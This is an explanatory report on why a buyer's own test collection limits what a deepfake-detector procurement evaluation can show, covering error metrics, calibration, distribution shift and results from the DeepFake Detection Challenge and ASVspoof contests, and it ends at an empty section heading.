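# How a buyer's own test collection limits what a procurement evaluation can reveal

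## What a buyer's test of a detector measures

A deepfake detector is a program that estimates whether a recording, image or video is genuine or AI-generated. Forensic laboratories, newsrooms, online platforms and call centres use detectors against impersonation and fabricated evidence. Before buying one, an organisation usually gathers genuine and fake samples, runs each competing product on them and compares the errors. These samples are the buyer's test collection, and how useful the comparison is depends on where they came from.

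Northmere, a fictional bank, has customers who phone a call centre to move money, and it checks their identity partly by voice. Barr (2025) said in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that banks often do this and that AI tools may defeat it. Three vendors offer Northmere a detector for cloned voices. To compare them, the bank picks 2,000 recorded calls at random, each from a different customer who has since confirmed making it. It then makes 500 fakes, 100 with each of five popular voice-cloning tools (tools that produce fakes are called generators), and plays them down its own phone lines. Product A makes the fewest errors on the 2,500 files, and the bank buys it.

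### From a recording to a decision

In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) used SSL-AASIST, a typical research detector. Its first stage is a large neural network that learned the general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. This network turns about four seconds of audio into numerical features. A smaller network condenses the features into 160 numbers, and a last layer uses these to compute one value for "genuine" and one for "fake". The score is the difference between the two values.

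To turn scores into decisions, someone must set a threshold and treat every file that scores above it as fake. Here are invented results for product A, whose scores run from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).

| Threshold | Fakes missed, of 500 | Miss rate | Genuine calls flagged, of 2,000 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 2% | 200 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4% | 80 | 4% |
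| 0.7 | 50 | 10% | 20 | 1% |

The miss rate is the share of fakes that pass as genuine, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine samples that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine customers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, here 4%. Another common measure, the AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one fake and one genuine call in which the fake has the more suspicious score. If the fake scores higher in 985,000 of the 1,000,000 pairs here, the AUC is 0.985. Guessing would give 0.5.

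Error names vary between authors. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, point out that the abbreviation FA stands for flagged genuine speech in one earlier paper and for missed fakes in another. Papers also differ on whether a high score means real or fake speech. In *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025), it means the speech is real. Anyone comparing reports from several vendors has to check how each report defines its errors and scores before comparing the results.

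EER has a more serious drawback for a buyer. The evaluator sets the threshold knowing which files are fake, whereas a bank must set it before the calls come in. Zhou and Wang tested a detector that had an EER of 0.21% on ASVspoof 2019, the public benchmark that supplied its training data. When they kept the threshold from that result and ran the detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings of public figures, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 11.2%, which alone would suggest a weakened but usable product.

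The failure can also go the other way. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) used the 2019 material to test a related detector trained on a newer benchmark, ASVspoof 5. Its EER was 7.84%, yet at a fixed threshold of 0.5 it missed 59.43% of the fakes.

Adjusting the scores cannot make such a problem visible in the EER. Zhou and Wang proved that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the EER unchanged, because the files keep their order and can still be divided into "fake" and "genuine" in the same ways, only at different thresholds. The same holds for the AUC. Both measure how well a product ranks files. Neither measures calibration, which is how well the scores work with a threshold fixed in advance. The organisers of the ASVspoof contest described calibration as a "hitherto ignored issue"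 in *ASVspoof 5* (2024).

Vendors' default thresholds can differ widely. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's account of a comparison it won, lists one rival that flagged 1.0% of real speech and missed 23.1% of fakes, and another that flagged 53.7% and missed 3.6%. These figures call for some caution because a competitor published them, but a buyer can easily measure the same error rates on its own files.

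### The case for testing on the buyer's own calls

The best reason for Northmere to do this work rather than rely on published benchmarks is that results depend heavily on the genuine speech in the test. Kwok and colleagues paired the output of 164 generators with nine kinds of genuine speech and computed an EER for every pairing. For one detector, tested on the same fakes throughout, the average EER was 1% when the genuine speech was news-style reading and 22% when it came from interviews.

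Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, regrouped these results and found conversational speech consistently harder than read speech. Calls to a bank are conversational, and Northmere has an archive full of them. Outside data collectors cannot obtain such calls, for legal or practical reasons, as the same authors note.

Phone lines also affect a detector's accuracy. In *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) passed test recordings through six codecs, the programs that compress speech for mobile and internet calls. The EER worsened by 5.30% on average across three detectors, even without simulated data loss on the line. Performance stayed stable when the researchers retrained the detectors on similarly processed audio. Two products may therefore differ on the bank's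 lines mainly because only one vendor trained on telephone audio.

Compression can even change which product performs best. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, compared a classifier that used 36 acoustic features with one that used only four. On the original data, the larger classifier was clearly better, with an EER of 9.5% against 17.0%. On audio from a range of codecs, the larger classifier's EER was 23.5% and the smaller one's was 22.9%. That last gap is tiny, and both models are simple and much weaker than current commercial products. Still, a buyer who tested only on the original data would have chosen the larger classifier for an advantage that disappears on phone audio.

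Testing on its own calls also gives Northmere a statistical advantage, because it drew the 2,000 genuine calls at random from the traffic that the detector will handle. With 20 false alarms among them, the usual 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, and it applies to the bank's own customers. No outside laboratory can match that, however good its methods. The bank can also use the calls to choose its threshold, which would have exposed the failure that Zhou and Wang describe before it affected any customers.

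Finally, the bank can keep its collection private, which prevents vendors from training on it or tuning their products to score well on it, as they can with public benchmarks. This protection ends if the bank uploads the files to a vendor's cloud service and the vendor keeps them. Official advice also favours testing with one's own data. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a programme of the US standards institute NIST, prepares forensic examiners to build test sets specific to their agency, with data that represent the conditions of use. Under a US federal rule, agencies test AI with their own data.

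### Five tools on one date

None of these arguments applies to the fakes, because Northmere could sample genuine calls from an archive but no such archive exists for future attacks. Its staff used five generators that they had heard of and could get to work that month. The interval for the miss rate at the 0.7 threshold is about 8% to 13%, but it applies only to further fakes from the same five tools in the same proportions, and fraudsters may use other tools or a different mix.

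The proportion of fakes from each tool in a test collection can by itself make the average miss rate misleading. Suppose a bank tests a detector on 100 fakes from each of five tools, and the detector misses 2, 3, 4, 6 and 35 of them. The average miss rate is 10%, but a fraudster who uses the last tool gets through 35% of the time, even though the bank has already tested fakes of that kind. A fraudster who has tried all five tools will use only that one.

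Attackers can choose from far more tools than the bank's five. Kwok and colleagues say there are thousands of speech generators and assume that attackers will use whichever are hardest to detect, so they report the worst result along with the average. For the most robust of their three detectors, the average EER over all generators was between 1% and 14%, depending on the genuine speech used. Against the worst generator, it was between 31% and 90%. (Above 50%, a detector tends to rank fakes as more genuine than real speech.) These maxima probably overstate the danger somewhat, because the worst of 164 estimates is partly due to chance, but the gap is too large for chance to explain all of it.

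Testing more tools would help the bank, but the number of samples needed grows multiplicatively. Berisha and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the number of samples per condition by the numbers of devices, codecs, languages, speaking styles, attack tools and so on. With 20 generators, six codecs, five languages and 100 fakes for each combination, Northmere would need 60,000 fakes, and one more codec would add 10,000. Berisha and colleagues call the growing shortfall "coverage debt" and argue that security depends on worst-case performance, because attackers look for the gaps. Even 60,000 fakes would include none from a generator released after the test. Berisha and colleagues point to the ASVspoof 2021 contest, where the best system's error rate jumped when the organisers introduced new attacks and conditions.

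### Three ways the traffic can change

Statisticians call it distribution shift when the data a system processes in use differ from the data it was tested on. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. A detector has only two labels, genuine and fake, so this distribution has three parts: what genuine files are like, what fakes are like, and how common fakes are. At a given threshold, the false alarm rate depends on the genuine files, the miss rate depends on the fakes, and the share of alarms that are correct depends on all three parts.

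**Genuine traffic.** Northmere might change its telephone supplier, or open a branch in a region where customers speak another language. Prokeš and colleagues note that changes in channel, codec, language or speaker can raise false alarms without any new kind of attack. They built a monitor that compares each incoming recording with the detector's training data and sends unfamiliar ones for review. It sent about four in five of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation recordings, both genuine and fake, even for detectors trained on the training part of the same benchmark. The monitor is deliberately strict, so this figure is weak evidence of how often those detectors were wrong, but it does show how much genuine speech can vary within a single benchmark. The bank can measure the false alarm rate again on a fresh sample of genuine calls, without needing any fakes.

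**Prevalence.** Fakes made up 20% of Northmere's collection. At the 0.7 threshold product A flagged 450 fakes and 20 genuine calls, so 96% of its alarms were right. Real traffic contains far fewer fakes. The share of correct alarms is

prevalence × catch rate ÷ (prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate),

where the catch rate is 100% minus the miss rate. With the same error rates as product A, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the result for a prevalence of 1%: only about 48% of flagged items are fake. If one call in 1,000 is fake, then 100,000 calls produce 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and the share is 8%.

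Prevalence also changes over time. Barr cited a twentyfold rise in deepfake attacks over three years. A rise of that size, from 0.1% to 2% of calls, would increase the share of correct alarms from 8% to 65% with no change in the detector. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term "prior probability shift" for this kind of change, in which the proportions of the classes change but the characteristics of each class do not. Northmere can correct for it with the formula if it has a reasonable estimate of how common fakes are.

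Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, ask evaluators to state the prevalence behind any such figure. They add that a correct alarm does not prevent the loss if it comes after the money is gone, and that tests on stored files cannot record this outcome.

The fakes used in attacks change over time. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Ge and Yamagishi, 2025) tested a large detector on successive batches of generators from a growing public collection, with genuine speech from the same source each time. The equal error rate (EER) was 0.40% on the oldest batch and 6.42% on the newest. Further training on eight hours of speech from the newest generators reduced the EER on the newest batch to 0.57%, compared with 3.99% after training on eight hours from the oldest. A vendor can therefore update a detector, but the update works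 best with samples of the new fakes, which somebody has to obtain first.

Nobody had designed those generators to beat that detector. Fraudsters may do so, or may choose existing tools that beat it, so attacks can depend on the detector in a way that the rest of the traffic does not. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model this as a game between a defender and an attacker. Normal behaviour is "random and exogenous", meaning that it does not depend on the defender's classifier. The attacker picks the attack with the highest reward, minus a penalty if the classifier flags it, so the best attack depends on the classifier. In equilibrium, the attacker imitates normal behaviour but uses only the patterns with the highest rewards. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024)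 points out that training data stop matching the data in use once people respond to the classifier. The same is true of test data. Northmere measured its miss rate on fakes that nobody had chosen with product A in mind, and installing product A gives fraudsters a reason to choose differently.

The attacker in the game knows what normal behaviour looks like and what each attack would earn him. Most fraudsters know less, but they can learn by trying. Each call that goes through unchallenged shows a fraudster that a tool works, and Barr observes that criminals lose little when an attempt fails, while banks must review and test each new defence before using it. Some fraudsters will simply keep using whatever tool is popular. The five-tool test should predict quite well how the detector will perform against them, at least until another tool becomes popular, but Northmere cannot tell from its 2,500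 files what share of its attackers they will be.

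## What the DeepFake Detection Challenge found

Northmere's staff made all of its fakes, so the bank cannot tell how product A would do on anyone else's. Facebook could test this in the DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a contest for video detectors that it ran with Microsoft, Amazon and academic partners from December 2019 to March 2020. It scored the same detectors on videos it had made and on videos from the internet, and they did far worse on the internet videos. The contest did not separately test whether detectors fail on unseen generators, though people often cite this result as proof that they do.

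### How Facebook built the tests

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company produced its videos. It paid 3,426 actors, who all agreed to let it alter their faces, and filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting or makeup. Only 960 of them appear in the final dataset because time and computing power were limited. Each fake is a face swap, a video in which one person's face replaces another's.

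Most of the swaps were made with deepfake autoencoders, because people usually made public deepfakes with autoencoder software such as DeepFaceLab. This software has one encoder, which learns what two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, and a separate decoder for each face. To make a swap, it encodes a frame of one person and decodes it with the other person's decoder. Facebook also used a simpler method that warps the pixels of one face to fit the outline of another. The remaining methods, Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN and StyleGAN, use generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

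No actor in either test appeared in the training clips.

| | Training set | Public test | Hidden test, organiser's half | Hidden test, internet half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 119,154 | 4,000 | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| People | 486 actors | 214 other actors | 260 other actors | people in online videos |
| Face-swap methods | autoencoder, warping, Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN | the same, plus StyleGAN | the same as in training | whatever the makers had used |

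Fakes made up 84% of the training clips and half of each test set. Facebook left the training clips unedited but altered about 79% of the test clips, for example by adding blur, noise or text, or lowering the encoding quality. Some edits appeared only in the hidden test set, including a dog mask and a flower crown like those in social media apps.

According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 teams submitted 35,109 models, or about 17 each. During the contest, a leaderboard showed teams their models' scores on the public test. Facebook then ran the final entries on the hidden test, which no team had seen, and awarded the prizes based on those scores.

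### What 82% and 65% measure

The best-known scores from the contest, 82.56% on the public test and 65.18% on the hidden one, belong to different models. The first is the score of the model that led the public leaderboard. The second is the score of the eventual winner, Selim Seferbekov, whose model had ranked fourth on that leaderboard. Some accounts credit the higher score to the winner. VentureBeat quoted Facebook's chief technology officer as telling reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy". *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, by Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay, gives both scores for the best entry and treats 65% as its result on internet videos, although the score covers the whole hidden test.

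It is also unclear from the official pages what the percentages are percentages of. Meta AI calls them accuracy, which normally means the share of videos classified correctly. On its page for the dataset, Facebook AI calls the same two numbers average precision, a measure of ranking. Neither label fits well, and the likely explanation lies in the log loss, the measure that decided the contest. Each detector had to give a probability that a video was fake, and its log loss was

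−(average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores ln 2, or about 0.693. Confident mistakes are expensive: a detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum for that video, against 0.01 if it had given it 99%.

The winner's log loss on the hidden test was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, so the 65.18% figure is almost certainly the log loss converted into a percentage. If so, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the winning model gave to the correct answers, and a detector with that mean can classify a much higher percentage of videos correctly. When Trabelsi and colleagues reran the winning model on the organiser's half of the hidden test, it classified 92.68% of the videos correctly. If its accuracy on the whole test had been 65.18%, it would have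 classified only about 38% of the internet videos in the other half correctly, which is far worse than guessing. The figure is just as unlikely to be average precision, because the best models reached 0.753 on the internet videos alone, which were the harder half.

### Where the scores fell

Dolhansky and colleagues report the log loss of the five winning entries separately for each half of the hidden test. The public ranks come from Meta AI.

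| Final rank and team | Public rank | Log loss, organiser's videos | Log loss, internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2. WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3. NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4. Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5. The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |
| Answering 0.5 every time | | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If 82.56% is also a converted log loss, the leader on the public test scored about 0.192. The five winners did about as well on the organiser's half of the hidden test, despite its new actors and edits, so almost all of the fall in performance came from the internet videos. The teams' many attempts at the public test also do not seem to have distorted their scores much, because a model tuned to those 4,000 clips should have done noticeably worse on new clips from the same source.

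On the internet videos, the winner was only slightly better than a detector that always answers 0.5, and NTechLab was slightly worse. The detectors still had some ability to tell fakes from genuine videos. The best AUC on these videos was 0.734, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are fake, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. The best average precision was 0.753, while random scores would give about 0.5 if half the videos were fake.

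NTechLab's model did well on one measure and poorly on another. At a threshold strict enough to catch only 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. But its log loss was poor because it was too confident in many of its wrong answers. An organisation with some labelled internet videos could reduce this calibration error by rescaling the scores. Rescaling would not help much with the remaining fakes. At a threshold that caught 90% of all the internet fakes, only 54% of the videos the winner's model flagged were fake. If half of the internet videos were fake, it would have flagged about 77% of the genuine ones.

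### Why the fall does not measure the effect of new generators

Facebook encouraged the common reading by saying that the results show detection of unseen generation techniques to be "still a hard and open research problem", as quoted in Kahn (2020), *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*. But Facebook's half of the hidden test used only face-swap methods that were also in the training data. The only new method in Facebook's footage, StyleGAN, was in the public test, where the leading scores were good. Those scores are weak evidence about detecting new generators, because StyleGAN's swaps were the worst of all the methods, with eyes that often looked in different directions.

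Some of the internet fakes must have come from generators whose output the detectors had not been trained on, but the number is unknown and may have been a minority. Facebook had used autoencoders for most of its own fakes because people used them online, although the public versions differ in design. The internet videos also differed from the training clips in other ways, each of which could have raised the error.

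One is the genuine material. Meta AI says that the hidden test included makeup tutorials, paintings and other videos that a detector might easily misclassify. If a detector flags a genuine video of this kind as fake, the error is a false alarm that was not caused by a generator.

The people in the videos also matter. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) matched 4,945 of the organiser's hidden test clips to records of the actors' age, gender and apparent skin tone. The winning model's log loss was 0.147 for actors with the palest of six skin types and 0.265 for those with the darkest. Facebook made all these clips by the same process, so a different mix of people could change a detector's score even if the generator stayed the same.

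The effects of editing are hard to predict. Across the test clips, Dolhansky and colleagues found added noise and overlaid faces among the hardest alterations. The flower crown, which covers part of the forehead, was the hardest overlay, yet the dog mask, which hides the nose and mouth, was one of the easiest. Internet videos undergo further editing and compression, often several rounds of it, and their makers may have retouched the fakes by hand, whereas Facebook produced its swaps automatically and in bulk.

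All these differences arrived together, so new generators could have caused a large or small share of the fall. To measure that share, an evaluator has to change only the generator. *UniGADD* (2026) comes closer to this by leaving one generator at a time out of the training data and comparing accuracy on that generator with accuracy on the others. The five detectors it compared had average accuracies between 80% and 94% on generators they were trained on and between 54% and 86% on those left out. The drops ranged from about 9 to about 36 percentage points. New generators can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, as Wang, Ge and Yamagishi also found for speech, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the detector.

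The cause matters to a buyer because the remedies differ. Northmere can compress its test files again if compression is the problem, and it can include more kinds of customers if the detector does badly on some voices, but neither step helps against future generators.

### How well the first test predicted the second

Dolhansky and colleagues interpret the same results more hopefully, as evidence that training on the DFDC data carries over to real deepfakes. Entries that did well on the public test tended to do well on the hidden one, and average precision on the organiser's videos correlated with average precision on the internet videos. The AUC of 0.734 partly supports this interpretation, since a detector that had learned only the quirks of Facebook's footage should have scored close to 0.5.

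One team's result also fits the correlation. In *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias report that their team's log loss rose from 0.44 on the public test to 0.56 on the hidden one, but that the team fell only one place in the ranking. Most other entries also did worse on the hidden test.

However, a correlation across the whole field is little help to a buyer, such as a bank, choosing among three serious products. About 40% of the submissions did worse on the hidden test than a constant answer of 0.5. A test that separates these from working detectors will produce a healthy correlation even if it cannot rank the good ones. The lowest-ranked of the five winners on the public test was 37th, still in the top 2% of 2,114 teams. The public test was good at identifying entries that deserved a closer look, but it predicted the winners poorly.

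The ranking of the five winners nearly reversed between the two halves of the hidden test. NTechLab was best on the organiser's videos and worst on the internet videos, while the Medics went from last to second. The reversal is partly arithmetic. The five won on their combined scores, which were within 0.01 of each other, so any winner that did better on one half had to do worse on the other.

Trabelsi and colleagues tested the five models on 1,000 fake and 1,000 original videos from FaceForensics++, an older public dataset. These videos had played no part in choosing the winners. The fourth-placed model classified 92.0% correctly, the winner 75.2% and NTechLab's model 70.6%. On the organiser's videos, all five had scored between 90.9% and 93.9%. A buyer with only the organiser's videos would have seen five nearly equal products and might have picked NTechLab's, which had the highest accuracy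 there and the lowest on FaceForensics++. The models' ranking on FaceForensics++ may not hold on a third collection either.

The official ranking also depended on a decision about the rules. According to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), Facebook removed the top two teams' entries because they had used outside training data in a way it did not allow. The original leader, All Faces Are Real, had collected faces from YouTube videos and used a public set of Flickr portraits, and it disputed the decision. More varied training data may have helped these entries on the internet videos, which would fit the idea that the source of the footage mattered, but two entries are weak evidence. First and second place in the final ranking differed by only 0.0004 in log loss, so their order is not a reliable sign of which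 entry was better.

### Changes since 2020

The DFDC is too old for its scores to represent those of current products. Its winners built their detectors from image-recognition networks such as EfficientNet. In a recent contest that Hopf and Timofte (2026) organised, the top entries relied on large foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on very broad data. These entries also combined several models and were trained on deliberately degraded material.

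Generators have also changed. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) used two versions of DeepSpeak, a newer collection of genuine and fake videos. A fairly simple detector reached an AUC above 0.99 when trained and tested on the same version. It did worse when trained on one version and tested on the other, and the drop was greater for the detector trained on the older fakes. The study attributes this to the better quality and greater variety of the newer fakes. But the two test sets share no people or generators, so here too part of the drop may come from the change of faces.

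## What the ASVspoof speech challenges found

In the DFDC, the generators, the people and the footage all changed at once. ASVspoof, a series of contests for detectors of fake speech, separates these changes somewhat better. In the latest edition, the organisers tested detectors on new attacks within a single collection and later had four of the best tested on other collections. The detectors handled most of the new attacks. On the other collections, their error rates were usually two to six times as high, even where the fakes were almost ten years old.

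### From 2015 to 2021

Researchers founded the series to protect systems that verify a caller's identity by voice. The first contest, in 2015, drew 16 teams, and one on replayed recordings followed in 2017. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) reports 63 teams and fakes made with the newest neural networks of the time. The 2021 edition added telephone transmission and compression. The organisers call each way of making fakes an attack, which is usually one generator, sometimes with further processing of its output.

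Detectors did worse on unfamiliar attacks from the first challenge. In *ASVspoof 2015*, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) gave teams examples of five attacks for training, then tested their detectors on those five and five others. The average equal error rate (EER) was 3.3% on the known attacks and 9.3% on the unknown ones. The team with the lowest EER on known attacks, 0.003%, had an EER of 5.2% on unknown ones. Error rates were close to 50% on one unknown attack, which used the speech program MaryTTS. Wu and colleagues warned that fraudsters would probably concentrate on whichever attacks worked best.

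In the 2021 contest, 33 systems competed in a task on compressed deepfakes. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the best EER was below 1% on the subset used for scoring during the contest, but every system's EER exceeded 15% on the final test. The final test added more types of compression and two more source collections, with 26 new speakers and many new generators. Errors were much higher on those two collections than on the material from 2019, but speakers, recordings and generators had again changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

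### The design of ASVspoof 5

The fifth edition, ASVspoof 5, took place in 2024 with 53 teams. Earlier editions had relied mostly on recordings of about 100 people in a sound-deadened room. According to the database paper, *ASVspoof 5*, the organisers took the new edition's genuine speech from audiobooks that almost 2,000 volunteers had read at home or in an office with their own equipment. Outside specialists in speech synthesis built the attacks.

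| | Training | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 400 | 785 | 737 |
| Genuine recordings | 18,797 | 31,334 | 138,688 |
| Fakes | 163,560 | 109,616 | 542,086 |
| Attacks | 8 | 8 | 16 |

No speaker or attack appeared in more than one part of the dataset. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks were adversarial, meaning their makers had processed an existing fake to raise the error rate of a detector, a speaker-verification system, or both. The organisers also compressed much of the evaluation speech, both genuine and fake, in 11 ways.

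The new attacks resembled the training attacks more than the table shows. Most generators end with a vocoder, which turns computed sound features into audio. All eight training attacks used the HiFi-GAN vocoder. Six of the nine non-adversarial evaluation attacks also used it, and two more used a vocoder derived from it. A detector that had learned to recognise traces of HiFi-GAN therefore had an advantage on eight of the nine. The ninth, A19, again used MaryTTS, which joins short pieces of recorded speech and needs no neural vocoder.

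Teams could enter under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, they trained their detectors only on the contest's training data. In the open condition, they could also use other data and foundation models trained on very large quantities of speech, provided that none of this material overlapped with the evaluation set. The organisers separated the conditions because a foundation model may have been trained on the recordings used to make a contest's fakes, which would make comparisons with other detectors unfair.

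### What an error costs

ASVspoof 5 ranked detectors by a detection cost function (DCF), which weights the two kinds of error by how much they matter. The organisers' papers use "miss" and "false alarm" the other way round. In the terms used here, the function is

DCF = miss rate + β × false alarm rate,

β = (cost of a false alarm × share of genuine recordings) ÷ (cost of a missed fake × share of fakes).

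The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and weighted a missed fake ten times as heavily as a false alarm. This gives β = (1 × 0.95) ÷ (10 × 0.05) = 1.9. A system that accepts every recording has a miss rate of 100% and no false alarms, so its DCF is 1. Any detector with a DCF above 1 does more harm than good under these assumptions.

Northmere's product A has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% at the 0.7 threshold. With β = 1.9, its DCF is 0.10 + 0.019, or about 0.12. If only one call in 1,000 is fake and a missed fake still costs ten times as much as a false alarm, β rises to 99.9 and the DCF to 1.10. The bank would then do better with no detector. If a missed fake instead costs 1,000 times as much, which is plausible for a large transfer, β falls to about 1 and the DCF to 0.11. A contest ranking therefore depends on the organisers' assumptions about costs and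 prevalence, and a buyer with other costs may get a different ranking.

The minimum DCF is the lowest value any threshold can give, and the organisers found it after looking at the correct answers. The actual DCF uses a threshold they fixed beforehand. They ranked the teams by the minimum DCF.

### Which attacks were hard to detect

The organisers supplied a version of AASIST, a well-known research detector, as a baseline. The 2024 summary of the contest, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, reports an EER of 29.1% for this baseline. The best closed entry reached 8.6% and the best open entry 2.6%. The open entries benefited from foundation models, and some also from extra training data, so the improvement has more than one cause. All the genuine speech is read English, so these results may not hold for calls to a call centre.

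In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was A19, the oldest technology in the evaluation set. Two of the newer voice cloners, A21 and A29, were the easiest of the attacks that the organisers discuss in detail. The likely reason is that the closed entries had trained only on fakes made with the HiFi-GAN vocoder, and A19, which used no vocoder, had none of HiFi-GAN's traces. The same thing had happened in 2015, when all five training attacks used vocoders and only the MaryTTS attack, which did not, had error rates close to 50%.

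In the open condition, A19 was among the easiest attacks. Both conditions used the same evaluation files, so the difference came from the detectors. An attack's difficulty therefore depends on the detector, and its age is a poor guide to how a given product will handle it. A bank that chose its test fakes from this year's most convincing voice cloners would have left out A19, the attack on which most closed-condition entries did worst.

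A28, a ready-made version of a public voice cloner called YourTTS, was the hardest attack for the open entries, with a minimum DCF of 0.33. Its design doesn't easily explain this, since one of the development attacks was also based on YourTTS and A29 came ready-made from the same public toolkit. The organisers could identify A28 as the hardest attack only by testing it.

Average results also hid differences between the entries. The results paper, *ASVspoof 5*, notes that the order of the three best closed entries changed from attack to attack. A buyer comparing them on a few generators could have ranked them in any of several orders, depending on which generators its staff picked.

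Adversarial processing usually made fakes harder to detect. Processing that targeted detectors substantially raised the minimum DCF for one voice cloner, while processing that targeted speaker verification had a smaller effect. The attack builders had tuned the detector-targeting version on AASIST, without access to the teams' entries, so an attacker can weaken a detector without access to it. However, the winning closed entry did better on two of the processed attacks than on the unprocessed originals. Open entries had much lower minimum DCFs than closed entries on adversarial attacks, though usually still higher than on ordinary ones.

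Compression also made detection harder, especially with Encodec, a codec that uses a neural network to shrink and rebuild audio. On speech that had passed through Encodec, the best closed entry had a minimum DCF of 0.35 and the next best 0.55, while the three best open entries stayed below 0.2. Conventional codecs with the narrow frequency range of ordinary telephone calls were the next hardest. A neural codec can leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those of a vocoder, and the organisers now doubt that such traces are a reliable sign of a fake. A bank's detector could therefore flag honest customers whose calls pass through such a codec.

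### The same detectors on other collections

After the contest, the organisers invited the teams with the five best open entries to run their systems on other collections. Four accepted, but the winner, coded T45, was not among them. Each system scored 3,000 genuine recordings and 3,000 fakes from each collection, including In-the-Wild, the recordings of public figures that Zhou and Wang also used. The table gives the EERs in per cent.

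| Test collection | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone task | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

Only one of the 20 EERs on other collections is below 10%. These figures are also lenient, because each EER uses a threshold set for that collection. A bank that kept its old threshold could not have lower rates of both kinds of error.

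The 2015 row is the most informative. The best team that year, which had training data from the same collection, achieved an average EER of 1.2% on attacks that predate modern voice cloning. Nine years later, four systems with far more powerful models had EERs above 10% on the 2015 data. The two calculations differ slightly, since the 2015 figure averages separate EERs for each attack, but that could hardly account for a gap of this size. The sophistication of the attacks cannot explain the newer systems' higher error rates.

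The ranking of the four also changed between collections. On ASVspoof 5 they were about one percentage point apart, which would give a buyer little reason to prefer any of them. T43 was slightly behind the others there, far behind on the 2019 collection and the 2021 telephone task, and clearly ahead on In-the-Wild.

The organisers also trained their own detector, based on the foundation model wav2vec 2.0, and tested it on 14 sets of recordings. These are some of its EERs after training on only the ASVspoof 5 training set.

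| Test set | EER |
|---|---|
| DFADD | 1.5% |
| In-the-Wild | 2.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | 5.2% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 8.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.6% |
| FakeOrReal | 12.6% |
| Codecfake | 21.7% |
| ADD 2022, track 1 | 24.1% |
| Sonar | 25.6% |
| Average of all 14 | 11.7% |
| All 14 pooled | 15.2% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector with an EER of 1.5%, and a rival could truthfully report 25.6%. Its results also suggest that a detector does not always do best on material like its training data. It made far fewer errors on In-the-Wild than on ASVspoof 5, whereas the four contest systems did better on ASVspoof 5. The adversarial attacks and heavy compression in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set may explain some of this.

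The pooled EER is higher than the average partly because it uses one threshold for all 14 sets, though pooling also gives large sets more weight. More varied training data gave a limited improvement. The best combination, ASVspoof 5 with the training data from 2015, reduced the pooled EER to 12.7%.

### New generators or new collections

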